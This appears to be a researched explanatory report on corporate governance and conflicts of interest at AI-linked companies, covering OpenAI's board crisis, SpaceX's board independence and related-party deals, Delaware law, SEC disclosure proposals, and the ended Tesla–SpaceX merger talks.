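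Many employees no doubt thought that Altman was the best person to run OpenAI and that the board had explained itself badly. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The board had the power to dismiss Altman but could not keep the company together without him. Musk's suggestion that he might build AI products outside Tesla gave him similar leverage over Tesla's board, although he also had a fifth of the votes.

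The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (Heath, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI’s board after investigation into sudden firing*, March 2024). According to OpenAI's summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, and the old board had acted within its broad discretion. The summary did not cover Altman's outside investments, and OpenAI did not publish the full report.

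OpenAI said it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines and set up a whistleblower hotline. The board also assigned an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. The changes are sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether they would keep him out of the early stages of a deal such as Helion's.

### Musk v. OpenAI and the official inquiries

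Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued Altman, Brockman and the company over its move away from being a nonprofit. He sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal while owning a competitor, xAI. OpenAI argued that his donations had come without conditions and that it had to restructure to raise enough money to compete.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal and that the jury answered questions only about the time limit. The verdict therefore neither clears Altman of self-dealing nor supports the accusation.

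Some of the testimony was still damaging. Musk's lawyers cited eight witnesses who had questioned Altman's honesty, according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026). Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". His honesty is particularly important here because conflict policies usually rely on executives to report their own interests.

On May 8 the House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for its conflict policies since 2015, audit committee records and a briefing by May 22. Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's conduct before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The SEC declined to comment. Both letters relied heavily on press reports and trial evidence, and neither was a finding of wrongdoing.

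OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a public offering in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026 and says the nonprofit will still govern the company afterward. Before selling shares to the public, OpenAI must publish a prospectus that discloses its larger related-party deals, which could give investors their first official account of the Helion agreements.

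## What the rules on director independence and disclosure require

A public company's stock exchange sets rules on who sits on its board and who reviews its deals with insiders. The SEC decides what the company must tell investors about those deals. Most of these rules use fixed limits, such as $120,000 or three years. Fixed limits are easy to apply, but they work better for consulting fees than for friendships or for wealth a director made by backing the same founder for twenty years.

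### The exchange rules

Tesla, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet list on Nasdaq, and Oracle lists on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The listing manual of the NYSE (2026) requires a majority of independent directors on the board and three committees made up entirely of independent directors. The audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditor, the compensation committee sets the chief executive's pay, and the nominating committee proposes new directors. Nasdaq's rules are much the same, except that a company's independent directors can choose nominees by voting among themselves instead of using a committee.

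The board itself decides whether each director is independent. On the NYSE, it must find that the director has no material relationship with the company. On Nasdaq, it must find no relationship that would interfere with the director's independent judgment. Some ties disqualify a director whatever the board thinks:

| Tie | NYSE limit | Nasdaq limit |
|---|---|---|
| Job at the company, or a close relative who is an executive officer | Within the past three years | Same |
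| Pay from the company, apart from board fees | More than $120,000 in any 12 months of the past three years | Same |
| Business between the company and the director's firm | More than $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the past three years | More than $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater, in this year or any of the past three |
| Work on the company's audit | Within the past three years | Same |
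| Job as an executive at a firm whose pay committee included one of the company's executives | Within the past three years | Same |

The exchanges also require independent directors to review related-party deals. On the NYSE, they must do so in advance and prohibit any deal they find "inconsistent with the interests of the company and its shareholders", as quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Approves NYSE Amendment of Related-Party Transaction Review Requirement*. The NYSE briefly extended this review to smaller deals in 2021. According to Debevoise's *NYSE Further Amends Related Party Transaction Approval Requirements* (2021), it restored the $120,000 minimum that August because the wider rule had disrupted routine business.

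Nasdaq's version is looser. It requires ongoing "appropriate review and oversight" of such deals, but does not require directors to review a deal before it is made or to block a bad one. Neither exchange's review rule requires the directors to hire their own appraiser.

### What a controlled company may skip

If one person or group holds more than half the votes for electing directors, the company does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent compensation and nominating committees. Tully wrote that SpaceX qualifies for these exemptions because Musk owns more than half of its shares. Musk owns less than half, but eligibility depends on voting power rather than share ownership.

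The argument for the exemption is that majority owners should be able to run what they own, and that a board accountable to no one in particular might serve them badly. This is more persuasive for a parent company with 80% of the shares than for a founder with 14% of the shares and 61% of the votes, as at Meta, but the exchanges treat both the same.

An SEC rule still requires a controlled company to have an independent audit committee. Committee members can't take consulting or advisory fees from the company or be its affiliates, so a controlling founder can't serve. The exchange's rule on reviewing related-party deals still applies. If the founder's share of the votes falls to half or less, the company has a year to meet all the rules it was exempt from.

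SpaceX told investors that it would use "certain of these exemptions". Its board at the time of the June 2026 offering looked like this:

| Director | Other positions and ties | Found independent? | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla | No | None |
| Gwynne Shotwell | President of SpaceX | No | None |
| Antonio Gracias | Runs Valor; director of Neuralink and The Boring Company | No | Compensation and nominating |
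| Ira Ehrenpreis | Tesla director; runs a venture capital firm | Yes | Compensation and nominating (chair) |
| Luke Nosek | Co-founder of PayPal; runs a venture capital firm | Yes | Compensation and nominating |
| Randy Glein | Co-founder of DFJ Growth, a SpaceX investor | Yes | Audit (chair) |
| Steve Jurvetson | Tesla director from 2009 to 2020; runs a venture capital firm | Yes | Audit |
| Donald Harrison | Google executive | Yes | None |

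By the board's own count, five of SpaceX's eight directors are independent, so the company did have the independent majority that the pension funds feared it would lack. It could lose that majority at any time without breaking any rule. The exemption SpaceX did use lets Gracias, whom the board did not find independent, sit on the committee that oversees Musk's pay and recommends new directors.

The rules keep Musk off the audit committee, but his votes decide who sits on it, and all eight board seats come up for election every year.

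### How SpaceX's audit committee reviews deals

SpaceX's prospectus describes a written policy under which the audit committee approves or disapproves deals of more than $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of any class of shares, and their close relatives and housemates. Musk and Gracias both qualify, so a new contract with Tesla or a fourth Valor lease should go to the committee. Nasdaq's rule does not strictly require that the committee have the power to disapprove such deals.

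A committee member with an interest in the deal may not take part in the discussion or the vote. But the committee began with only two members, and SpaceX had up to a year after listing to add a third. Until it did, one recusal would leave a single director to decide on a contract that might be worth billions of dollars.

The recusal rule applies to committee members. As SpaceX describes it, the policy does not keep Musk out of the negotiations that produce a deal. Altman's recusals at OpenAI had the same weakness. The policy also sets no standard for price. The committee must consider whatever facts it thinks relevant, which could include rival bids and an outside valuation, or just a short presentation by management.

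The policy approves some kinds of deals in advance, including pay for executives and directors. This is common because a compensation committee normally reviews pay instead. SpaceX's compensation committee includes Gracias, and Musk's last two awards covered 1.3 billion shares. An award to a founder can be worth far more than most contracts with his other companies.

### Ties that the exchange tests catch and miss

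The payments test probably disqualified Gracias, although SpaceX does not give its reason. xAI paid Valor $885 million under its equipment leases in 2025. If Valor received that money as revenue, it would have needed total revenue of at least $17.7 billion to stay within Nasdaq's 5% limit, far more than an investment firm managing about $55 billion earns.

Antonio Gracias's friendship with Elon Musk would not have automatically disqualified him as an independent director. Tesla kept him as its lead independent director while he also sat on SpaceX's board. Musk's brother Kimbal could never count as independent at Tesla while Elon was chief executive, because Nasdaq and the NYSE both treat a sibling as family. No exchange has found a workable way to measure a friend's loyalty, though it may be at least as strong as a brother's.

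Ehrenpreis passes the payments test for a different reason. The test covers directors who are executives, partners or controlling shareholders of the other company, but not those who only sit on its board. So he can count as independent at both Tesla and SpaceX while they trade with each other. But he owes a duty of loyalty to each company, and when they negotiate a price, he cannot get the best deal for both.

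His pay from Tesla doesn't count at SpaceX either. The tests cover money from the listed company and from parents and subsidiaries in the same group, and Tesla is neither a parent nor a subsidiary of SpaceX. Pay for Tesla's directors can be large. In 2023 they agreed to return about $735 million to settle a claim that they had overpaid themselves, without admitting wrongdoing. The defendants included Ehrenpreis, Gracias and Jurvetson.

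The pay test does not count investment gains either. At the offering price of $135, Nosek's SpaceX shares were worth about $4.5 billion, Ehrenpreis's about $185 million, and those held by Valor's funds about $68 billion. Much of the Valor holding belongs to the firm's clients. NYSE explains that it does not treat even a large shareholding as disqualifying by itself because its concern is independence from management.

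That makes sense for most decisions, because a director with billions of dollars in SpaceX stock has reason to want SpaceX to do well and would lose money if it overpaid Tesla. It makes less sense when a director has also invested in the founder's other companies, or hopes to. Venture investors compete to invest in a successful founder's next company, and one who blocks a deal may not be invited. The independence tests do not cover a director's hope of investing in the founder's future companies.

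The percentage limits also allow large payments at large companies. SpaceX said that payments between it and Harrison's employer, Google, had stayed within the 5% limit in each of the past three years. On SpaceX's 2025 revenue of about $18.7 billion, Google could have paid it more than $900 million that year and Harrison would still have counted as independent. Google also owns SpaceX shares and competes with xAI. None of this gives Harrison an obvious reason to favor Musk personally, and he may be in a better position to disagree with Musk than most of his colleagues are.

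### How Delaware courts examine directors' ties

Delaware judges have traditionally asked more broadly whether a particular director could decide impartially about a particular person's deal. Passing a stock exchange's independence test counted in the director's favor but was not conclusive.

Ordinary friendship usually did not disqualify a director from counting as independent. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004), a suit over Martha Stewart's media company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors were not beholden to her just because they were her friends and moved in the same social circles. But in *Delaware County Employees Retirement Fund v. Sanchez* (2015), a director had been close friends with the company's chairman for about fifty years, and his main job was at a business over which the chairman had substantial influence. The court held that these facts together were enough for the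 suit to go ahead.

Less direct ties can also undermine a director's independence. In 2003 a Delaware judge held that two Stanford professors had not shown they were independent enough to investigate insider trading claims against Oracle directors, including Larry Ellison. The accused directors had close ties to Stanford, including as donors, and Ellison had discussed giving it much more. Neither professor stood to gain personally, and both would have passed a stock exchange's independence test.

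In the 2024 decision on Musk's Tesla pay, the judge applied the same approach to two of SpaceX's current directors. She found that Gracias had become enormously rich by investing in Musk's companies and that his family and Musk's took holidays together. She also described long-standing personal and business ties between Musk and Ehrenpreis, who chaired the committee that negotiated the award. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award in December 2025, ruling that cancelling it was the wrong remedy. It did not decide whether the judge had been right about Musk's control and the board's process.

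Under a March 2025 change to Delaware law, courts presume that a director of a listed company is disinterested in any deal to which he is not a party if the board determines that he meets the exchange's independence test. When the deal involves a controlling shareholder, the board must also apply the test to the director's ties with the controller, as though the controller were the company. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing that the director has a material interest in the deal or a material relationship with someone who does. Under the same law, a director is not suspect merely because the controller nominated him.

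Friendship can still count as a material relationship, so the older cases still have some use. But a shareholder now needs stronger evidence of it, usually before he can question anyone under oath. Company files rarely document friendships, and the judge in the Tesla case learned much of what she knew from a trial.

Supporters of the change argue that companies could not predict which ties a judge would find disqualifying, and that boards would have trouble recruiting people who knew the industry but not its leading figures. This argument has some merit, especially in AI, where a few dozen investors and executives have all worked with one another. But the legislature borrowed tests designed to measure independence from management. When applied to a controller, they help identify conflicts arising from jobs and fees, but they don't account for a director's gains from investing alongside him.

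The presumption protects directors of listed Delaware companies such as Alphabet and Oracle, but not those of SpaceX and Tesla, which are now Texas companies. OpenAI Group is also a Delaware company, and its directors could gain the presumption when it lists. Under either exchange's test, Nubank or BNY would probably have to pay OpenAI hundreds of millions of dollars a year before the payments alone disqualified the OpenAI director who runs that company.

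### What companies must disclose

Item 404 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main list of what companies must disclose outside their accounts, requires a listed company to report any deal of more than $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. The company must name the person, describe the interest and give the dollar amount. It must also describe how it reviews such deals and identify any that did not go through the usual review. Companies disclose most of this once a year, often months after signing the contracts.

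Because the threshold is low, companies must report many small deals. Besides $20.2 billion of leases, SpaceX reported $1 million of tunnel construction by Musk's Boring Company and $3 million for using an aircraft that Shotwell and the finance chief own together. Even so, *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal* says the disclosure may be "underwhelming" compared with that of some other large startups.

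One reason may be that SpaceX included xAI's and X's earlier dealings only if they continued after the merger. If a contract between xAI and another Musk company ended in January 2026, it could be missing from the list.

Item 404 also says that a person does not have a reportable interest in a deal just because he is a director of the other company, even if he and other related persons together own up to a tenth of it. SpaceX has to report its purchases from Tesla because of Musk's position and stake there. If Ehrenpreis were the only link between the two companies, SpaceX might not have to report them.

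American accounting rules separately require companies to describe material related-party deals in the notes to their accounts. The rules set no dollar threshold for materiality, so a $5 million contract that SpaceX must report under Item 404 may be too small to appear in the notes. Companies can also leave out ordinary pay and deals between companies whose accounts are combined, such as SpaceX's 2025 investment in xAI.

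Under the accounting rules, a company may state in its accounts that a related-party deal was on the terms unrelated parties would have agreed only if it can substantiate the claim. SpaceX's assurance about its contracts with Tesla appears outside the accounts, in a part of the prospectus that the auditor does not audit.

A private company does not have to publish any of this. Its board can have no independent directors, or only one director, as xAI's did. It generally has to start reporting to the SEC only when a class of its shares has 2,000 holders, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count toward either number. The company cannot legally defraud its investors, but the public has no right to see its contracts, which is why the exchange ratio in xAI's purchase of X stayed unpublished until SpaceX prepared to go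 public.

### Changes the SEC has proposed

In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending the reduced reporting requirements for small and new companies to about 81% of reporting companies, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026). Only "large accelerated filers", with at least $2 billion of shares in public hands, would have to follow the full rules.

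Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* (2026) explains that no company would join that group for at least 60 months after its offering, however large it was. If the SEC adopts the rule as proposed and applies it to companies that have already listed, SpaceX, worth more than $1.7 trillion at its offering price, would qualify for the lighter rules until June 2031. OpenAI would get the same five years after listing.

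Companies in the lighter group would no longer have to describe how they review related-party deals, though they would still have to report deals above $120,000, according to Reed Smith's *SEC Proposes Major Reforms to Shelf Registration Eligibility*. They would also not need an auditor to check management's assessment of their financial controls. Shareholders of a company like SpaceX would know that it had leased equipment from a director's firm, but perhaps not whether anyone independent had approved the lease. The savings might justify that for a small company, but describing the review would be a minor expense for a company that can sign $20 billion of leases with one director's firm.

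A second proposal, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), followed on November 13 and would concentrate pay disclosure on the chief executive and the finance chief. At SpaceX, that could reduce what investors learn about Shotwell's pay. She received $85.8 million in 2025, mostly in stock options, while Musk's reported pay was $54,080. Musk has had primary responsibility for deciding her pay, although the board approves her stock awards. She is also one of the directors who oversee him. The proposal is not final, and companies should prepare their 2027 shareholder documents under the existing rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

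Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reported that SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda has also suggested raising the $120,000 threshold. The SEC set that figure in 2006, and prices have risen by more than half since then. A moderate increase would do very little harm to shareholders of the largest AI companies, since the deals that could seriously hurt them are thousands of times larger.

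## Special committees and votes by outside shareholders

Exchange rules require independent directors to review a founder's deals, but they don't require anyone to bargain with him. For a deal as large as a merger, a board can add two stronger protections. It can hand the negotiation to a special committee of directors with no stake in the deal. It can also promise not to go ahead unless outside shareholders approve in a "majority-of-the-minority" vote. A committee can study confidential forecasts and push for a better price. Shareholders see less and can only approve or reject the deal, but the founder did not choose them. American companies mostly use these protections voluntarily, partly because courts then tend to review the deal less strictly.

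### How a special committee works

A board creates the committee by passing a resolution. It normally picks two or three directors after checking their ties to the founder and to the other company. Passing a stock exchange's independence test is not enough to qualify a director for the committee. If the founder chose the whole board, he also chose everyone who could serve on the committee, so adding a new director helps only if someone other than the founder finds that director.

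The resolution also sets the committee's mandate. A strong mandate lets the committee negotiate, consider alternatives and refuse. In 2004 the mining group Grupo México proposed selling one of its companies to Southern Peru Copper, which it also controlled. Southern Peru's board told its committee only to "evaluate" the deal. A Delaware judge later found that the committee had looked for ways to justify Grupo México's price instead of asking whether Southern Peru had better options. The board must also promise not to approve the deal without the committee's recommendation. Otherwise, the founder could ignore a refusal and go to the full board.

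The committee then hires its own bankers and lawyers, and how it pays them affects their advice. A bank that will earn $5 million for its work and another $45 million if the merger closes has a strong reason to find the price fair. A bank may also hope for future business from the founder's other companies, whatever the committee pays it.

The founder should stay out of the committee's meetings and avoid discussing the deal with its members or advisers. Keeping his managers neutral is harder. They prepare the forecasts that the price depends on, and they will still work for him after the committee finishes.

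The committee's bargaining power comes mainly from its willingness to reject a deal. It usually can't start an auction, because a controlling shareholder can refuse to sell his own shares to a rival bidder. Rejecting a deal does little harm if the company can do well alone, but a refusal may be hard to sustain if the company depends on the founder's other companies for chips, data or money, even when the resolution clearly allows the committee to refuse.

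The committee normally dissolves once it has recommended or rejected the deal. Someone else then has to monitor how the founder's companies carry out any contracts between them.

### How a vote by outside shareholders works

A company first has to decide whose votes to exclude. The founder, his family and the entities he controls are easy cases. Officers who will receive something extra from the deal should also be excluded. Funds that own shares in both companies are harder to classify. A fund with 1% of the buyer and 3% of the seller gains two cents for every dollar the buyer overpays, but it has no tie to the founder and would normally count as an outside shareholder. In a 2008 study of American mergers, Gregor Matvos and Michael Ostrovsky found that mutual funds with shares in the buyer were more likely to support the deal if they also owned shares in the company being bought.

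How abstentions and unvoted shares are counted can decide the result. Suppose outside shareholders own 100 shares. They vote 42 for the deal and 33 against, abstain with 5, and leave 20 unvoted. The deal gets 56% if only votes for and against are counted, 52.5% if abstentions count as votes against, and only 42% if unvoted shares do too.

Michael Dell's purchase of his computer company in 2013 shows how much a vote by outside shareholders can be worth. He owned about 16% of Dell, and the original agreement required approval by a majority of all the shares that he and his allies did not own. Unvoted shares therefore counted as votes against, and about a quarter of the outside shares had not voted when the meeting was due. The buyers offered ten cents more per share if the company would stop counting unvoted shares. Dell's special committee refused until they added a special dividend of 13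 cents per share. The deal then passed under the easier voting rule, which cost the buyers roughly $350 million.

Shareholders also need enough information to judge the price. Before a merger vote, a listed company must send them a document that describes the negotiations, the committee's reasons, and its bankers' analysis and fees. Shareholders normally don't vote on a computing lease or a supply contract, so they receive no such document.

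A vote protects outside shareholders more if the founder accepts it as a condition before anyone discusses price. He then negotiates knowing that he must satisfy people he cannot pressure in private, and the committee can tell him that a low offer will fail. If the parties add the vote later, the founder might offer it instead of a higher price, or the committee might give it up to get one. Once a deal is signed, shareholders can only choose between its exact terms and no deal.

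Requiring a vote can also prevent useful deals. A group of shareholders hoping for a higher price can block a deal that would benefit everyone, and a founder may not bother to propose a useful contract if he expects a long campaign over it. For years Britain required outside shareholders to approve large related-party deals at its main listed companies, but it dropped that requirement in July 2024. Its rules now rely on the board, an outside adviser's opinion that the terms are fair and reasonable, and an announcement to the market.

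### Oracle's purchase of NetSuite

In 2016 Oracle agreed to buy NetSuite, an online accounting software company, for $109 a share, or about $9.3 billion. Larry Ellison owned about 28% of Oracle and about 40% of NetSuite. By the earlier formula, he stood to gain about 12 cents for every dollar Oracle overpaid.

Ellison withdrew from Oracle's discussions, and the board gave a committee of three other directors the power to negotiate, consider alternatives and reject the deal. The committee hired its own bank and law firm. It first offered $100 a share, NetSuite asked for $125, and they settled closer to the committee's figure. This looks like real bargaining, although Oracle's managers, who worked closely with Ellison, supplied much of the committee's information. After a trial, a Delaware judge concluded that Ellison had not controlled the deal.

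NetSuite's outside shareholders could also block the deal, because Oracle could complete the purchase only if holders of most of the shares not tied to Ellison agreed to sell. T. Rowe Price, an investment manager that owned nearly a fifth of NetSuite, wanted $133 a share and declined to sell at $109. Oracle refused to pay more, and holders of about 53% of the eligible shares accepted its offer.

The vote protected NetSuite's other owners, who needed it less than Oracle's outside shareholders because, like Ellison, they wanted a high price. Oracle's outside shareholders would have lost from an overpayment, but they had no vote, because American law seldom requires one when a company buys another for cash. They had to rely entirely on the committee.

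### Facebook in 2016 and Meta in 2026

A committee at Facebook, now Meta, had a much less convincing record in 2016. Mark Zuckerberg had promised to give away 99% of his shares but wanted to keep control of the company. Facebook planned to give every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share they owned. Zuckerberg could then have sold or given away two-thirds of his stake without losing any votes.

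A committee of three directors negotiated with Zuckerberg. One of them was Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had long advised him. Shareholders who sued over the plan accused Andreessen of coaching Zuckerberg by text message while the committee was questioning him. In one message Andreessen warned that a "line of argument is not helping", and in another he told Zuckerberg that they were now "cooking with gas".

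The committee did get Zuckerberg to agree that he would lose his extra votes if he left the company's leadership. But a founder who learns the other side's objections during the negotiation has little reason to offer more than the minimum. The plan also did not need separate approval from outside shareholders, so it passed on Zuckerberg's own votes. Facebook defended the committee's work but abandoned the plan in September 2017, days before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. As a result, no court ruled on the accusation against Andreessen.

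Zuckerberg said Facebook's rising share price had made the plan unnecessary, because he could now fund his philanthropy by selling fewer shares. This suggests the committee might have rejected the plan outright without harming anyone, though its members could not have known in 2016 how far the price would rise.

Meta proposed another new class of stock in October 2026. Fortune reported that Zuckerberg had told directors he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions of dollars. Outside shareholders have good reason to keep a chief executive they value near the company's headquarters. But the tax would fall on him, so they also need someone to ask what they would get in return for helping him avoid it. Since Zuckerberg can win an ordinary shareholder vote alone, outsiders could block such a plan only if it required their separate approval.

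### The talks between Tesla and SpaceX

Tesla had allowed for a possible merger before it announced a committee. According to *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it signed $30 billion of credit agreements on September 29, 2026 that permitted a combination with a company Musk controls, as long as two investment-grade credit ratings were in place for 90 days. This doesn't mean that anyone had decided on a merger, since any careful lender to Tesla would have considered the possibility.

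Musk confirmed the talks on SpaceX's October 20 earnings call, according to Thesis9's *Why Did Tesla and SpaceX Call Off Their Merger?* (2026). *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk* (Chittum, 2026) reports that he called himself a "conflicted party" and complained that "two groups of people are talking and I can't be in the conversation". Some people involved in the talks feared that his public support would invite shareholder scrutiny and delay the process by several weeks, according to The Korea Times' *Tesla, SpaceX suddenly end mega-merger talks over valuation deadlock* (2026). A committee member who knows what the founder wants may feel pressure even without direct contact from him.

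Tesla gave its committee a mandate to explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, as quoted in Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. This was broad enough to include arrangements short of a merger. EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Review Combination With Deal Terms Still Undisclosed* (2026) reported that any deal would need the committee's recommendation, so its members could refuse one.

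The negotiators' names became public only in late November, in a Financial Times report summarized in 凤凰网's *特斯拉与SpaceX合并新进展，五名谈判董事曝光* (2026). Robyn Denholm, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung represented Tesla. Randy Glein and Roelof Botha, the former head of the venture capital firm Sequoia, represented SpaceX. The companies had found no direct financial conflict for any of the five, but all had long-standing connections to Musk. Botha had worked with him at PayPal. Denholm and Wilson-Thompson were the two members of the committee that negotiated Musk's 2025 pay award. Tesla hired the investment bank Evercore, and SpaceX hired Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had led the lending for Musk's purchase of Twitter.

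During this period, Google executive Donald Harrison also resigned from SpaceX's board after 11 years, reportedly without any disagreement with the company (Free Press Journal, *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years*, 2026).

#### The approvals each side needed

SpaceX's outside shareholders could not have stopped a merger in an ordinary vote, so their protection was the two-person committee. Tesla's shareholders had both a committee and a vote that Musk could not win alone. EconoTimes reported that approval required 1.98 billion votes in favor, of which Musk could have supplied about 700 million.

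This was not a majority-of-the-minority vote, because Musk's shares would have counted. It could still have been harder to win than one. Suppose a founder owns a fraction m of the shares and votes for a deal, and holders of a fraction t of all shares take part. The deal needs half of all shares, so the founder must win

(0.5 − m)/(t − m)

of the other votes. This is more than half whenever t is less than 1 − m. With 19.9% of Tesla, and leaving aside the unearned shares from his 2025 award, Musk would have needed more than half of the other votes at any turnout below about 80%. If turnout had reached 90%, he would have needed only 43%. Tesla's rule therefore protected outside shareholders well mainly because so many of them don't vote.

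#### Why the price was hard to agree

When the talks ended, Tesla's market value was $1.62 trillion and SpaceX's was $1.79 trillion. At those values, Tesla's shareholders would have received about 47.5% of the merged company, with each percentage point worth about $34 billion. Since Musk owns about 20% of Tesla and 46% of SpaceX, moving one point from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's would have made him about $9 billion richer.

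But Tesla's shareholders had reason to expect a premium. Nejat Seyhun, a finance professor, told Chittum he expected some resistance at no premium and none at 20%, 30% or 40%. A 30% premium would have valued Tesla at about $2.1 trillion and given its shareholders 54% of the merged company. SpaceX's shareholders would have lost unless the merger created about $490 billion of new value. At a 40% premium, Tesla's shareholders would have owned 56%, close to the 57% at which Davis estimated Musk would lose his voting majority. Tesla's and SpaceX's committees could easily have disagreed about these numbers even without considering Musk.

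#### How the talks ended

On December 3 Denholm told Tesla's shareholders that the two boards were "making good progress", according to TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026). Four days later the companies announced that the talks were over, and both committees dissolved. Tesla named valuation as one of the points in dispute, while SpaceX cited "price and other terms", according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026).

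In June, legal experts thought that shareholders who objected to a merger could do little about it, according to The Business Times' *Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). That may well be true of shareholders acting alone, but five directors did not deliver a merger that the chief executive of both companies had publicly endorsed. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, told Reuters that Tesla's committee was able to reject the deal because Musk does not control Tesla, and that ending the talks might be a negotiating tactic. Shawn Campbell, an investment adviser who owns shares in both companies, saw the outcome as proper governance by independent directors.

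Neither of them had seen the offers. The companies' short announcements are consistent with several explanations. Tesla's committee may have held out for a fair price, or SpaceX's may have refused to pay one. The directors may have agreed on a price and then decided that Tesla's shareholders would reject it, or Musk may have let people know that he would rather wait than accept a smaller stake. If the merger had gone to a vote, the companies would have had to publish an account of the negotiations. Because the merger failed before then, shareholders may never learn which side said no, or whether Musk really stayed out.

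The talks are also unusual because Musk needed other people's votes. He did not need them when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and that merger agreement lists no approval from a special committee. A founder who can choose when to appoint a committee may do so only when he expects to need its approval.

TechSpot reported that Tesla received $626 million from selling Megapack batteries to SpaceX in the first nine months of 2026, and the two companies' joint chip project, Terafab, continues. With the committees gone, these deals go back to the companies' ordinary review processes.

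### What research has found

The clearest evidence on votes comes from Israel, where many listed companies have a controlling shareholder. In *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (2020), Jesse Fried, Ehud Kamar and Yishay Yafeh examined a 2011 reform. Before it, a company needed only a third of the outside votes to approve pay for its controller or his relatives. The reform raised this to a majority and required a new vote at least every three years.

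Pay for controllers and their relatives fell after the reform. Some quit and others kept working for little or nothing, in circumstances suggesting that outside shareholders would have rejected their old pay. The law changed for everyone at once, so the result does not depend on honest companies volunteering for a vote. It also casts some doubt on the usual defense that very high pay is needed to keep controllers in their jobs, since some stayed for almost nothing.

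A pay package is easier to judge than a merger, though, because shareholders can compare it with what other executives earn. They have no similar benchmark for the value of a young AI company. A controller who loses his salary might also take value in other ways, such as a supply contract. Nan Li's 2021 study of India, which is closer to that problem, found that companies reduced related-party deals after a 2014 rule barred interested shareholders from voting on large ones.

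American researchers have mostly studied buyouts in which a controlling shareholder buys all the shares he doesn't already own. A lower price benefits the controller at the outside shareholders' expense. Thomas Bates, Michael Lemmon and James Linck examined such offers from 1988 to 2003 and found no sign that controllers systematically took advantage of other shareholders. When the offers were announced, outside shareholders received more than their proportional share of the expected gains. Special committees and the threat of lawsuits may both have contributed.

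*Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs* (Guhan Subramanian, 2007) compares two ways a controlling shareholder can buy out the other shareholders. After court decisions in 2001, a controller of a Delaware company could make an offer directly to shareholders and face lighter court review than in a merger negotiated with a special committee. Outside shareholders received less in the direct offers. This suggests that a committee with the power to refuse can raise the price, but controllers chose the method themselves, and those who planned to pay less may have preferred direct offers.

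Fernán Restrepo studied what happened after Delaware courts began, in 2013, to reward buyouts that used both a special committee and a majority-of-the-minority vote. Controllers used the combination much more often, but he found no significant change in what outside shareholders gained. Perhaps one good protection already provides most of the benefit, or perhaps lawyers learned to follow the steps without making the bargaining any tougher. Few such buyouts happen each year, so a study could also miss a modest improvement.

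The buyout studies are only a rough guide to deals between a founder's companies. After a buyout, the outside shareholders have cash and no longer depend on the founder, but after a stock merger they still own part of his company. They may therefore hesitate to reject a deal if they think doing so will damage their relationship with him.

### Letting outside shareholders choose some directors

In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argue that independent directors can't be relied on to resist a controller who decides whether they keep their seats. They propose giving outside shareholders a say in electing or removing some directors, who would review the controller's conflicts. The controller would still choose most of the board and run the business.

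Some countries already give outside shareholders a say in choosing directors. Italy reserves at least one board seat for a candidate nominated by minority shareholders. Israel requires its listed companies to have at least two outside directors, who normally need a majority of the outside votes to be elected. Britain has used a weaker system in which outside shareholders vote separately on independent directors, but if they reject a candidate, the controller can win a second vote after a delay.

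At SpaceX, the holders of Class A shares other than Musk might elect two of the eight directors. Musk's allies could outvote these two directors on rockets or data centers, but a Tesla contract or a Valor lease would need their approval. A director like Andreessen, negotiating with a friend who also controls his seat, would at least have colleagues whose seats depend on outside shareholders.

The proposal has some practical problems. Large index funds own shares in thousands of companies and may not look hard for candidates. Activist investors would look harder, but they could use a seat to pursue a quick profit. An AI company might worry about sharing its research plans with directors linked to investors in its competitors. At a company like Tesla, many individual shareholders admire the founder and might elect directors who do too. They would have every right to, but the proposal would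 then do little for a pension fund that disagreed.

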